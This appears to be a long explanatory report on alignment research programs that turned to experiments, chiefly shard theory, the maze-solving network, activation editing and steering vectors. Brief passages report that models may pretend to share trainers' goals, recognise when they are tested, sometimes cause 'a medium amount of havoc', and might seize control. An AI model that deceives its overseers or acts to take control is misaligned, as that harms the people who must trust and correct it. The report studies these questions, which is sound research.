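# Conceptual alignment programs that turned to experiments on neural networks

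## What a conceptual alignment program is, and how an experiment can test one

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. It covers today's chatbots, but the field grew out of worry about machines much more capable than people. Because nobody had such a machine to study, researchers drew on human psychology, evolution, decision theory and mathematics to work out how a very capable learner would form its goals, which concepts it would use, and whether anyone could find out what it knew. A *conceptual program* is a line of alignment research that reached its central claims by argument, analogy or mathematics. In an empirical program, researchers first measure something a trained system does, then look for an explanation.

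Several conceptual programs later looked for evidence in trained networks. Shard theory is an account of how reward during training shapes what a system values. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different kinds of learner will settle on the same summaries of the world. The company Conjecture tried to break language models down into understandable pieces, and later assessed that work itself. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, asked how to get a model to report what it knows rather than what people would like to hear. Whether the experiments that followed worked is a separate question from whether they bear on the original ideas, and answering the second question takes some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

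### Reading a network and intervening on it

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, arranged in layers. Text or an image goes in as a list of numbers, each layer transforms the numbers it receives, and the last layer produces an answer. The adjustable numbers in this arithmetic are the network's *weights*. Training sets them with an algorithm called gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the intermediate results, called *activations*, change with every input.

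A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. A large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind ChatGPT, makes a forward pass for each small piece of text it writes, so it can write out its working before it answers. Researchers call that working a chain of thought.

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a system acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes actions that preceded a high reward more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's judgments of the model's answers, usually through a second model trained to predict those judgments.

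Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents which sentences are true. She records its activations while it processes a thousand true sentences and a thousand false ones, then trains a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the activations to label each sentence "true" or "false". If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain information that separates the two groups. But the model may never use that information, and the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies truth in her sentences, such as familiar wording.

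To learn whether the model uses the information, she has to alter those activations during a forward pass and see whether the answers change. A large enough alteration will disturb almost any network, so she also needs to try random alterations of the same size and show that they do not have the same effect.

### Four outcomes for an idea

To compare these programs, this report uses four labels for what can happen to an idea when someone tests it. The researchers did not use these labels themselves.

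An idea is *supported* when it made a risky prediction that held. A prediction is risky if the main rival explanation made the predicted result unlikely. The prediction has to follow from the idea, and someone has to have spelled out the rival explanation.

A program is *weakened* when one of its predictions fails. A probe that finds nothing may just be a bad probe, so a failure is strong evidence only if the same method finds the effect in a case where everyone agrees it exists. The prediction also has to follow from the program itself, not from an assumption the experimenter added to make the test possible.

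A claim is *redefined* when its content changes to fit the evidence. Comparing the earlier and later statements shows whether the later one permits a result that the earlier one excluded. Redefinition is legitimate, but the results that shaped the new claim don't count as evidence for it, so it needs new tests.

A program is *set aside* when its proponents drop it without a decisive test, perhaps because they ran out of money, lost interest, or decided that time was too short. That is little evidence for or against the idea.

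Different claims from the same program can get different labels. A technique for changing a model's behaviour may also work well even if the theory that inspired it is false.

### Why a good fit can prove little

Let a theory and its only rival start at even odds, 0.5 each, and let the theory give some experimental result a probability of 0.9. The result appears. How much this helps the theory depends on *p*, the probability of the same result under the rival. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence,

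P(theory | result) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × *p*).

If *p* is 0.8, this comes to 0.45/0.85, or about 0.53, so a confirming result raises the theory's probability by only about three percentage points. If *p* is 0.2, it comes to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. It would take thirteen independent results of the first kind to raise the probability as much as one of the second. Failing the test would also lower the probability further in the second case, to 0.11 rather than 0.33.

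People easily get these calculations wrong when they do them after seeing the result. A loosely worded theory can fit several results, and its supporters may sincerely remember it as having implied the one that occurred, even though beforehand they would have given that result no more than a 50% chance.

The other problem is selective reporting. In the strong test, the telling pattern has a probability of only 0.2 if the rival is true. But if a researcher tries ten independent analyses of the data, the chance that at least one shows the pattern even though the rival is true is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. If she publishes only the analysis that worked, the correct posterior falls from 0.82 back to about 0.53. A dated prediction that specifies the analysis guards against both problems, which is why it matters so much whether a program wrote its predictions down first.

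### Whether present networks can test claims about future AI

All of this assumes that the experimenter is testing the right kind of system. In 2023, *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* bluntly denied this. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.) The piece argues that the word "AI" covers two different classes of thing. The first, which the classical worry is about, consists of agents that model the world, plot in private and outmanoeuvre people, and its only known members are humans and some human collectives. The second, which the experiments study, consists of whatever current training methods happen to produce.

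The post accepts the experimenters' conclusion that LLMs contain no hidden schemer, but argues that LLMs are therefore not the systems people were worried about, and that they will not grow into general intelligences. By analogy, it suggests that studying gorilla brains will not help anyone beat humans in a debate on moral philosophy. On this view, the features that make LLMs safe also limit them, so removing the limit would make them unsafe.

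One commenter pointed out that agents built from LLMs might become powerful while doing all their serious planning in written chains of thought, which people can read. This commenter saw about a 15% chance of AI that can automate research and development but can't do non-trivial planning inside a single forward pass. Another commenter thought the chance was much higher.

One of the originators of shard theory objected to using humans as the reference class. Humans also mostly care about other humans and tend not to destroy the world, so the same analogy can support the opposite forecast. An analogy supports a forecast only if the same mechanism produces the outcome in both cases. An analog computer, for example, can simulate a spring because similar equations govern both. Shard theory had at least proposed a shared mechanism, learning by local updates in a network that starts out more or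 less random. The objector could not see what mechanism the classical picture proposed instead.

One commenter also objected that the phrase "nearly no data" treats general intelligence as all-or-nothing. LLMs as useful as today's might have turned out as goal-driven as chimpanzees, which mostly need treats before they will cooperate, but they did not. The commenter estimated that the evidence from LLMs favoured, by 1.5 to 1 or 2 to 1, the view that AI can greatly speed up science without dangerous goal-pursuit. Starting from even odds, this small update raises the probability of that view to 0.60 or 0.67.

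The post's author replied with a fable about a tribe that adopts a puppy from a technologically advanced city, finds it loyal, and concludes that the city means no harm. Another participant said that the theories that predict catastrophe from superhuman systems also predict roughly the good behaviour seen in current ones. If that is right, *p* is close to 0.9, and the good behaviour of current chatbots cannot show which camp is correct.

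The author conceded that the title was partly clickbait and that current training does shed some light on how optimisation pressure and reward schedules work. The author added that shard theory also applies to general intelligences, though it leaves out something essential about them. For the programs discussed here, the concession about training matters more than the title, because an experiment on a small network can refute a claim about what training does to neural networks, but not a claim about what only a smarter-than-human system would do.

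By 2026 the post's forecasts looked weaker than its logic. It had said that scaling LLMs a thousandfold under the existing training setup would not give them agency. Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on supervising AI systems, described current AIs in the comments on Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), an essay about the field's move to practical work. He wrote that they could do a great deal of damage and mostly refrain, but that they sometimes wreak "a medium amount of havoc" under certain conditions. That behavior fits poorly with the idea of a tool that has no agency at all, though it doesn't prove that the AIs are secretly plotting.

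The author can still defend the claim, having allowed in 2023 that an LLM with a small modification or extra software around it might no longer count as a mere LLM. But this exemption makes the claim harder to test. One commenter had already complained that nobody could tell which kinds of further training would count, and unless the criteria are set in advance, the author can exempt any system that turns out to be dangerous. The reassurance that others took from well-behaved chatbots has also weakened.

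Conceptual work also has a mixed record. One well-known argument holds that training may produce models that only pretend to share their trainers' goals. A later commenter found that one of its premises had held up, because models do come to understand their own situation and even recognise when someone is testing them. But the argument did not account for chains of thought, which changed both how a model might deceive and how people might catch it.

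### The move to practical work, and its critics

Even supporters of experiments had misgivings early on. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a March 2023 essay, rates iterative experimentation above most "blue-sky theory work" because science usually proceeds that way. It describes a plan to push RLHF and similar methods as far as they would go, then have smarter AI systems help with supervision and research. The essay presents this as the closest thing the field had to a plausible plan and calls the lack of a better one embarrassing.

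*What just happened?*, by Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, gives the harshest account of what came of the plan. He recounts that around 2018, Paul Christiano and others had theoretical proposals for supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check unaided. One was debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. The engineering that followed was mostly RLHF, and Ngo thinks a far-sighted person determined to advance capabilities would have done very little of it differently.

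It certainly raised them. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. That work contributed to ChatGPT, and teams at DeepMind and Anthropic took a similar approach. Ngo writes that RLHF mostly did not lead to the more principled supervision it was supposed to. By the measure above, researchers had set the ideas aside even though the method was succeeding.

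Ngo explains this largely by motivated reasoning. This part of his case is weaker, because he is a participant judging other participants' motives. He claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on scaling, but withdrew the claim after readers brought evidence against it. He also says in the comments that he can't give a clear accounting to show that the practical turn did more harm than good.

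Harder evidence for the blurring he describes came from a commenter who had worked on *Safetywashing*, a study which found that about half of the safety benchmarks it tested correlated strongly with general capability. This is another form of the *p* = 0.8 problem. Any stronger model would be expected to score higher on such a benchmark, so a rising score is weak evidence for the alignment idea behind the test.

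Marks defended the practical approach in the same discussion. He first argued that the simple method has to come first, as a control. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the debating helped or whether the result came entirely from the human labels, as in plain RLHF.

He also doubts that anyone, including Ngo, can recognise progress by argument alone, and he values practical applications because they expose supposed insights that aren't real. He thinks the benefits of the practical turn should be counted properly. For instance, present models write out something close to their reasoning in readable text, which could easily have been otherwise. He concedes that he should change his own policy if the one followed by Christiano and others did make matters worse.

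Ngo replied that he does not want to forbid questions about capabilities. He objects that "does it work?" yields only a yes or a no, while a scientist studying debate could learn many other things from it. He praises experiments that investigate a puzzling phenomenon, including early work on the internal circuits of networks. He attributes most of what went better than expected to luck.

The two also disagree about what today's systems can show about later ones. Marks hopes that each generation of models will refrain from seizing control and help researchers secure the next. Ngo answers that developers have no reliable evidence of how close a takeover is, and would do better to ask which concrete properties of current models will persist as models become much more capable. That question is more useful than the one from 2023, and experiments can at least begin to answer it.

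Trying to satisfy both men at once has its own risk, at least in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* describes researchers who do the extra work of looking inside a model but are then judged by a practical metric, on which cruder methods do better. Because that metric also decides which projects continue, the researchers never get to pursue understanding for its own sake.

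## Shard theory and the maze-solving network

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory in 2022, after deciding that the classic arguments about AI risk mistakenly assume an advanced AI will have a single goal. They saw no good reason to expect this. They thought that people, and AI systems that learn from reward, have many goals that switch on and off depending on the situation.

They used *shard* to mean the computations that a certain kind of situation activates and that similar past rewards built up. Turner later summarized the theory in three parts. First, a trained *policy network*, which takes in a situation and outputs a probability for each possible action, computes abstractions along the way, such as whether a sentence is about cars. Second, some of its circuits come to influence decisions only when a certain abstraction is active, and these circuits are the shards. Third,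 the system's behavior is the combined effect of whichever shards are active at the time.

Suppose a man is about to see his mother again. On this theory, we should predict his behaviour by asking how the last visit went, whether he is shy and whether he will be tired, because these factors determine which shards become active. It would be a mistake to predict it by working out the best action for some fixed life goal.

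Another of Turner's examples, which resembles the later experiment, is that people probably care more about a friend when they can see him. According to shard theory, this is because the circuits behind this caring formed mostly while the friend was in view, so seeing him resembles the conditions in which they formed.

Pope and Turner explained this in long essays. In December 2022 Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, condensed it into nine theses, which the table below paraphrases. An experiment on one small network can test only some of them.

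| Chan's thesis | Can a maze experiment reach it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Shards, which influence decisions only in certain contexts, make a good model of agents | Yes, directly |
| 2. Shards mostly concern things in the agent's model of the world, not raw sensations or reward | In part, by finding what the internal signals track |
| 3. Active shards bid for plans, in a way that reinforcement learning shaped | In part: it can show the effect of past rewards, but the network may not plan at all |
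| 4. The reward function is a poor description of what the agent ends up optimising | In part, by moving the agent out of its training conditions |
| 5. Shards that are themselves agent-like will seize power | No |
| 6. The values an agent ends up with depend heavily on the course of its training and little on its architecture | Not with one network |
| 7. Developers can reliably shape final values by changing the schedule of rewards | Barely, by comparing networks with different training |
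| 8. Goal misgeneralization is not a problem for alignment | No |
| 9. Shard theory is a good model of how human values form | No |

At the end of 2022, Turner stopped writing theory and turned to experiments. In October 2024 he said he had done so because AI was moving quickly and he wanted to make a concrete difference. He also said that arguing on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, had worn him out, and that the researcher Andrew Critch had persuaded him that such arguments achieve little. As Turner remembers it, Critch advised him to do something other people couldn't do, and to bring up shard theory when they asked how he had done it.

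That is good advice for winning people over, but a demonstration can be impressive without being a risky test. Turner's first project included both impressive demonstrations and risky tests.

### The network and the questionnaire

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained maze-solving networks to study *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations. Turner and the junior researchers he was mentoring took one of these networks as it was. The network, which has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, steers a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image and produces a stack of grids, called *channels*, each marking where some pattern appears.

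The mouse starts at the bottom left. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares, and reaching it ended the episode and earned a reward of 10. After 200 million steps in 100,000 mazes, the network reached the cheese almost every time. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze, so it has nothing to explore. The mazes contain no loops, so only one direct route leads to any square.

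When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right instead. Turner's team wanted to know what inside the network determined which it did.

By early 2023 the team had finished its first round of experiments but published nothing. *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, which Turner posted under his online name, TurnTrout, invited readers to guess the results and promised that the team would publish whatever it had found, good or bad. Turner said that team members had privately recorded their own predictions throughout the project and would post them later. This was a limited form of preregistration, because Turner had already seen some of the results when he chose the questions.

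He asked which features of a maze would predict where the mouse went, and how few activations one would have to change to send it somewhere else. On the central issue, he offered three options whose probabilities had to add up to one: the network has a single internal objective that it plans toward, several goals that depend on context, or something weirder than either.

One reader, who had chatted with the team and tried to set aside any hints, expected the mouse to generally go right, but to head for the cheese when within about five squares of it. The reader thought straight-line distance would matter, but not path distance, reasoning that a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere and so can easily learn to approach nearby cheese wherever it is. The reader put a 65% chance on the team concluding that the network combined at least two sub-policies, one for cheese and one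 for the corner, and added that this seemed obvious.

Another reader also expected a mixture, with a rule of going to the corner prevailing when the cheese was far away. This reader put the probability of a single objective at 0.5% and that of "something weirder" at 99%, and declined to forecast the team's conclusions, writing "conclude what you want".

### Predicting where the mouse goes

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) begin *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* with the network's behaviour. They generated 10,000 mazes and ran the network once in each. They kept the 5,239 mazes in which the cheese lay outside its training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged at some square, which they called the *decision square*.

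Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. The team then used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, with three distances as inputs: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, and both the walking distance and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse was less likely to get the cheese when any of these distances was larger. The regression was right in 82.4% of mazes it had not been fitted to, with a little over a third fewer errors than always guessing that the mouse would succeed.

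So the network does not choose at random between cheese and corner. The distance between the two matters most. Leaving it out reduces prediction accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other two variables lowers it by less than a percentage point.

For shard theory, though, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is the most informative of the three. An agent that simply valued cheese and disliked delay would care how many steps away the cheese was, but would have no reason to care about its distance through walls. The effect resembles caring more about a friend who is in view. Turner had proposed checking for it before the project began, and the team said it had predicted the effect from shard theory, so this came closer to a risky prediction than anything else the team measured.

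It is also the least reliable result, because path distance and straight-line distance to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. Such a high correlation makes their effects hard to separate in a regression, which may even give one of them the wrong sign.

A reader warned of this in the comments on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the March 2023 blog post that first reported the results and has almost the same title as the later paper. The post listed four influential distances. The fourth was the distance from the decision square to the 5×5 corner region, and the sign of its effect surprised the team, because the mouse was more likely to choose cheese when the fork was farther from the corner. The team then repeated the regression on 2,000 random divisions of the data and on 200 random subsets of the variables to see which effects kept their direction. The fourth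 distance's effect did not keep its direction, and the distance used alone predicted slightly worse than always guessing "cheese". The team dropped it as a statistical artifact.

Mini and colleagues kept the straight-line distance to the cheese as a predictor, but the evidence for it was weak. In some regressions on a second batch of 10,000 mazes it had no predictive value, and the team could not explain why. They also ran the three-distance regression on thirteen networks from the same family, which differed in how large a region the cheese had occupied in training. Larger values of the other two distances predicted less cheese-seeking in all thirteen. The straight-line distance had a coefficient of zero in three networks and the wrong sign in a fourth, though some of that may be noise, since there were only about 550 mazes per network.

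In April 2023 the team said that Turner, in hindsight, would not have made this effect a headline result. The main text of the paper, which came out that October, still presents it as a sign that visual closeness activates the pursuit of cheese, though the appendix words this more cautiously.

### Finding the cheese signal and moving it

To study the network's internals, which the regressions leave out, the team moved the cheese around in a maze editor and watched the activations in a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. In eleven of the channels, a patch of positive values visibly followed the cheese.

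The team swapped activations between mazes to test whether the network uses these channels and whether they carry anything besides the cheese's position. They recorded the eleven channels while the network ran on a second maze, then substituted those values while it ran on the first. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the network's behavior, while values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should send it toward the wrong location.

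Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' values with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the action changed in 11% of cases. Much of the information in the channels is therefore about the cheese's position, though the 11% suggests that some is not.

In a second, less favourable measurement, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. Swapping the eleven channels changed the probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. So even the same-place swap, which should have made no difference, changed behaviour more for the cheese channels than for the random ones.

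The team admitted that this was weaker than expected. The team suggested that it might have picked channels with an unusually strong influence on behaviour of any kind, and that averaging over a whole maze can hide large changes at a few important squares. The second explanation fits the bigger gap at decision squares, but neither explanation shows that the eleven channels record only where the cheese is.

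In the most striking experiment, the team changed a single activation in channel 55, one of the eleven channels. Cheese normally produces values of around 0.6 in this channel. The team set the activation to +5.5 at a place where there was no cheese and let the rest of the forward pass run as usual. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best when the target was near the route to the top right. For many other targets, the mouse ignored the false signal, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

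To measure how well this works, the team removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct route to a target. For a route of *t* steps, this is the *t*-th root of the product of the step probabilities, so long routes don't score lower just because they have more steps. In 13×13 mazes, the average over all open squares was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, using a smaller value of +1.0 in each.

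At these probabilities, the edit pulls the mouse towards a place but falls far short of full control. A mouse that took the correct step with probability 0.647 each time would complete a ten-step route without a mistake about 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 about 2.6% of the time. It might still arrive after some wandering, which this measure doesn't count.

Real cheese at the target drew the mouse more strongly than either edit did. If the eleven channels were the whole mechanism, faking their signal should have worked about as well, so the team concluded that it had probably missed other cheese-seeking circuits. Part of the gap may also exist because an activation of 5.5 is far outside the range that the later layers normally receive.

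### What the forecasts were worth

The team concluded that the network has several goals that depend on context, and came to think there were more than two. The mouse often stops well short of the top-right region, which the team had at first dismissed as an exception to a simple explanation based on two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner.

Both outsiders had expected a mixture, so the result would not have surprised them. If a rival view gives the result a probability of 65%, the first outsider's forecast, and shard theory gives it 90%, then finding the mixture raises the probability of shard theory from 50% to only about 58%. The question was also a poor test because it asked what the team would conclude and the team graded itself, so the second forecaster was right to refuse to answer it.

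The training set-up makes a mixture of tendencies likely on almost any theory. Turner pointed out, in the comments on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, that "go to the corner" would not have earned full reward in training, because a mouse that reached the 5×5 region still had to find the cheese within it. He was arguing against people who expect training to produce one reward-maximising goal. But the same fact means that any successful network needed some way of getting to the top right and some way of homing in on cheese once there, and these tendencies can lead to different places when the cheese is moved elsewhere.

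The straight-line effect is no better as evidence for shard theory in particular, because the first forecaster also predicted it from the way convolutional networks process images. That forecaster wrongly expected path distance not to matter, so the architectural explanation is incomplete too. But even if the effect is real, it cannot show that rewards built a shard activated by visual closeness.

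The questions about editing the network are better tests, because outsiders doubted that editing would work. The first forecaster gave a 75% chance that hand-editing activations could not send the mouse to a range of chosen places in most mazes. The second gave a 35% chance that it could be done by changing at most 0.01% of the activations. The successful edits changed one activation in 32,768, or about 0.003%, which is below the smallest limit the question offered. It is harder to say whether they succeeded often enough, because the question required success in three-quarters of random mazes and the team reported average path probabilities.

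TurnTrout had also asked how far an edit could reduce cheese-seeking without impairing the mouse's ability to reach the corner. The second forecaster put the chance of a 90% reduction at 70% and the chance of a 99% reduction at 55%. The team lowered the median probability of choosing the cheese path from 0.81 to 0.03, a reduction of about 96%, by subtracting a fixed set of numbers from the activations. This result is only roughly comparable to the forecasts, which were about whether the mouse actually reached the cheese.

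The team's own forecasts are harder to judge. Turner wrote down some probabilities during the project, but none for the experiment that became best known. He had a hunch that moving the positive values in channel 55 would move the mouse, and in his excitement he tried it before recording a prediction.

### Several goals, or one goal and a poor view of it?

The team's results do not immediately rule out a simpler explanation. Perhaps the network has one goal, reaching the cheese, but often fails to detect cheese in places where it never appeared in training, and then heads for the place where cheese used to be.

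The network's internal activations are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Channel 55 activates at the cheese's position even where training never put cheese, so the network has usually detected the cheese by halfway through its layers. The false signal in that channel is about nine times stronger than normal, yet the mouse still ignores it in many places far from its route to the top right. The later layers seem to weight a cheese signal according to its position in the maze. The fallback explanation also does not easily explain why some mice settle outside the region where training put the cheese.

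However, this weighting can be described either as a cheese goal that depends on context or as part of a single, rather odd goal. The team tried to write down such a single goal, for an agent that gains a little value on every turn for being near the top right, gains a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, prefers value sooner, and doesn't know that the cheese ends the game. This agent would go for the cheese more readily when the cheese was a short walk away or near the top right corner, which are the two effects the team trusted most. The team doubted that this model would survive detailed comparison with the data, but said it deserved a fair test. The team also acknowledged that choices at decision squares alone cannot show whether the mouse's priorities change as it moves through a maze.

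Another analysis of the maze network proposed that many small components each respond to some feature of the input and push for a particular action, and that the last layers add up these pushes. The same component may push towards the cheese in one maze and towards the corner in another. The analysis treated this as basically a shard-theory picture, but if the proposed mechanism is right, there is no reason to expect one set of components for the cheese and another for the corner.

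### Does channel 55 hold a desire or a belief?

The team described channel 55 as part of the network's "cheese-seeking motivation". A commenter on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* wondered why, since moving the cheese would most obviously change an agent's belief about where the cheese is. Telling a hungry man that the cake is in the kitchen will send him there, but it doesn't change what he wants.

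The team replied, in part, that the cheese channels are not interchangeable. Several of them encode the cheese's position, but each seems to start a computation that promotes cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. So many versions would be unnecessary if the network relied on a single shared belief.

Turner replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a target that follows the cheese whenever there is cheese. By that definition, changing the network's representation of the cheese's location also changes the motivation. He added that any motivation must ultimately consist of operations that are not themselves motivational, and that the first few times people see a motivation broken down this way, they will wonder where the real motivation is.

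He is surely right about the last part, but the definition makes "we retargeted the motivation" true of any edit that fools the mouse about the cheese. The second forecaster had seen this problem before the results came out. This forecaster gave about a 12% chance that one could change what the agent was trying to do, without harming its maze-solving, by an edit less trivial than changing where the network perceives the cheese. The channel 55 experiment doesn't rule out that its edit makes just this trivial change. To show a change of desire, an experiment would need to produce a mouse that still registers the cheese correctly but no longer goes to it, or goes to something else instead.

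The commenter also thought the difference would matter in practice. With a clever agent that had complicated plans, people could not reliably predict what kind of behaviour would follow from changing its beliefs, so they could not dependably control it that way. Turner agreed, and said that controlling advanced AI by this method was not what excited him about the work. He wanted to understand how training builds motivational circuits in order to design better training.

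In the same discussion he said that the team had looked for shards and, he thought, found them. He said shard theory had suggested the project and the interventions, but he had not yet reviewed his recorded predictions to work out how much credit the theory deserved for the success.

### Is it a theory?

Several people complained that shard theory was too vague to be wrong. Turner replied to one of them that people could grade predictions such as "the policy sometimes pursues cheese" even if the intuitions behind them were informal. He agreed that the theory as a whole needed more precision and said he had started the maze project for that reason.

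Richard Ngo made a harsher version of the complaint in March 2024. He said shard theory was not a theory or even a hypothesis. He thought it mostly reworded many machine-learning researchers' existing assumption that a neural network is just a set of heuristics. He thought it would be more interesting to study how simple heuristics might combine into larger parts that behave more and more like agents with goals. Pope and Turner had steered away from this idea by comparing most shards to thermostats and bacteria.

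Turner replied that "just heuristics" suggested to him a heap of shallow statistical rules, whereas shard theory was about how heuristics interlock and build up into intelligence, and in what order they form. He said he had thought about how shards might act as one agent, but had burned out before getting past the basics. He had turned to experiments partly because he had not yet confirmed even his basic suspicion that real systems develop several situational shards. He now counted the maze network as evidence for it.

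The maze results don't settle this dispute. Turner can point to an internal signal for the target that the rest of the network uses to steer and that an experimenter can move. That is more structure than "a bag of heuristics" suggests. Ngo could answer that "go right, but go to the cheese when it is near" is a pair of heuristics, and that a forecaster wrote nearly those words before the results were public. To separate the two views, someone would have to derive a prediction from shard theory that a researcher who believes in heuristics would bet against.

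By October 2024 Turner had made some concessions about shard theory. He still considered it broadly correct and thought a formal version was possible, but he wished he had stated it as a list of clear propositions, which are easier to criticise, and had called it the "shard frame" instead of a theory. He also found it harder to say what the shards of a chatbot would be than to identify those of the maze network. A frame can be more or less useful, but no experiment can refute it, so the change of name is a step towards what this report calls redefinition.

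### Will shards merge as systems become more capable?

Even if the maze network does contain shards, a smarter system might not. In a podcast interview with Pope, Filan (2023) asked whether a superhuman AI would ruthlessly optimise one coherent objective or be a mishmash of desires activated by context. The classic worry about AI depends on something like the first.

One commenter argued that the maze network was too weak to provide evidence about shard theory. The commenter predicted that a better learner would just find the cheese, and that "it wants cheese" would describe it more simply and accurately than any list of shards. The commenter expected the same to happen for AI in general, at or below human level.

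Turner disagreed. He did not think the network lacked capacity, because it reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so did a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer. Even a network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15×15 region sometimes went to the top right rather than to the cheese. But he thought explicit search was very awkward for a network built like this one, and that learning it would take a considerably different architecture.

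He also distinguished choosing actions by predicting their consequences from pursuing the same objective in every situation, which the commenter had conflated. An agent can do the first without the second. He thought people choose actions this way, but that shards still describe them better than any fixed objective does. He thought the same of GPT-4 and offered to bet on it.

The commenter proposed training DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that learns a model of its environment, on the same mazes. The commenter would bet at even odds that it would get the cheese more than 90% of the time when the cheese could be anywhere, and gave a 20% chance that it would do so more than 99% of the time. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by the first result and very surprised by the second. This test is much better than the questionnaire's central question because the two sides expected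 different results. Even so, a perfect score would show only that the corner habit had gone, and Turner said the result would do little to support or undermine shard theory for language models.

Later work has made part of the commenter's case more plausible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper by Thomas Bush and colleagues, examined a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Like the maze network, it is convolutional, but it also has a memory and can process a position several times before it moves. Bush and colleagues used simple probes to read from its activations where it was going to walk and push the boxes. When they edited those activations, the plan and the behaviour changed. They concluded that the network had learned to search for plans, although nobody had built a planner into it.

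Turner had allowed that this could happen with a different architecture, so the result does not contradict him. It shows that planning can emerge from ordinary reinforcement learning in a fairly small network, but not that planning combines several goals into one, because Sokoban has only one goal, both in training and afterwards. Testing that would require training a network that plans in an environment where two goals coincide, then separating them, as moving the cheese did for the mouse.

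## Steering vectors, from the maze to language models

The maze project's most influential result was a method that doesn't require knowing what each channel does. A researcher runs a network on two inputs that differ in one respect, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the difference to the network's activations on later runs. A *steering vector* is a fixed set of numbers added in this way to change a network's behaviour without retraining it. Turner soon applied the method to language models and credited shard theory with the idea. It therefore matters both how well the method works and whether shard theory is the best explanation of why it works.

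### Subtracting the cheese

Mini and colleagues placed the mouse on its starting square and ran the network twice, once on a maze with cheese and once on the same maze without it. Both times they recorded the activations in the layer that contains the eleven cheese channels. The "cheese vector" is the difference:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese.

They then let the mouse move through the maze with the cheese in place and subtracted this vector during every forward pass. At the starting square, subtracting (with − without) from "with" leaves "without", so the network necessarily computes exactly what it would have computed in a maze with no cheese. But the team used the same vector at every other square, where the network receives a different image and the subtraction is not guaranteed to have this effect.

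It usually worked anyway, and this was the edit that almost stopped the mouse from choosing the cheese path. In most mazes the team looked at, the mouse behaved much as if the cheese weren't there. A vector from one maze also worked in another with different walls if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The vector therefore seems mainly to stop the network from detecting cheese in a particular place. As with channel 55, this looks more like changing a belief than a desire.

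In January 2023 Turner looked for other vectors of this kind and found none. A sceptical teammate later pointed out that if the method were as general as Turner hoped, the maze network should have more than one. Turner agreed and decided he would become much more pessimistic if he could not find a second within a day.

Peli Grietzer, another member of the team, had noticed that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when an open path led into the corner. So Turner edited a maze to open such a path, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. He gave this first attempt a 30% chance of working, but adding the resulting "top-right vector" drew the mouse into the corner even in mazes where it would normally have stopped short.

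The vector often worked in mazes other than the one it came from, although one from a small maze sent the mouse competently to the middle of a larger maze. In one maze, adding ten times the vector still produced fairly sensible behaviour, but adding twenty times made the mouse much more likely to go down or left. When the team subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same forward pass, the effects combined, and the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. This surprised the team, because training had not prepared the network for such additions.

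Turner made one properly blind prediction about the method. He had avoided looking at the other networks in the family, and gave an 80% chance that the cheese vector would clearly work in at least seven of fourteen. The vector worked in every network that ever took a detour to reach cheese, though one result was ambiguous.

Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make it less likely to go to the top-right corner. Turner wrote that he wished he knew why.

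Both failures make sense if the vectors change what the network perceives. The network already detects the cheese, so a second signal of cheese in the same place may add nothing. Likewise, removing the signal of an open path to the corner should make no difference in a maze that never had one. The team preferred to think that the top-right vector raises the priority the network gives to reaching the corner. But the vector came from two mazes that differed only in their walls, so it may instead make the network respond as if there were a path.

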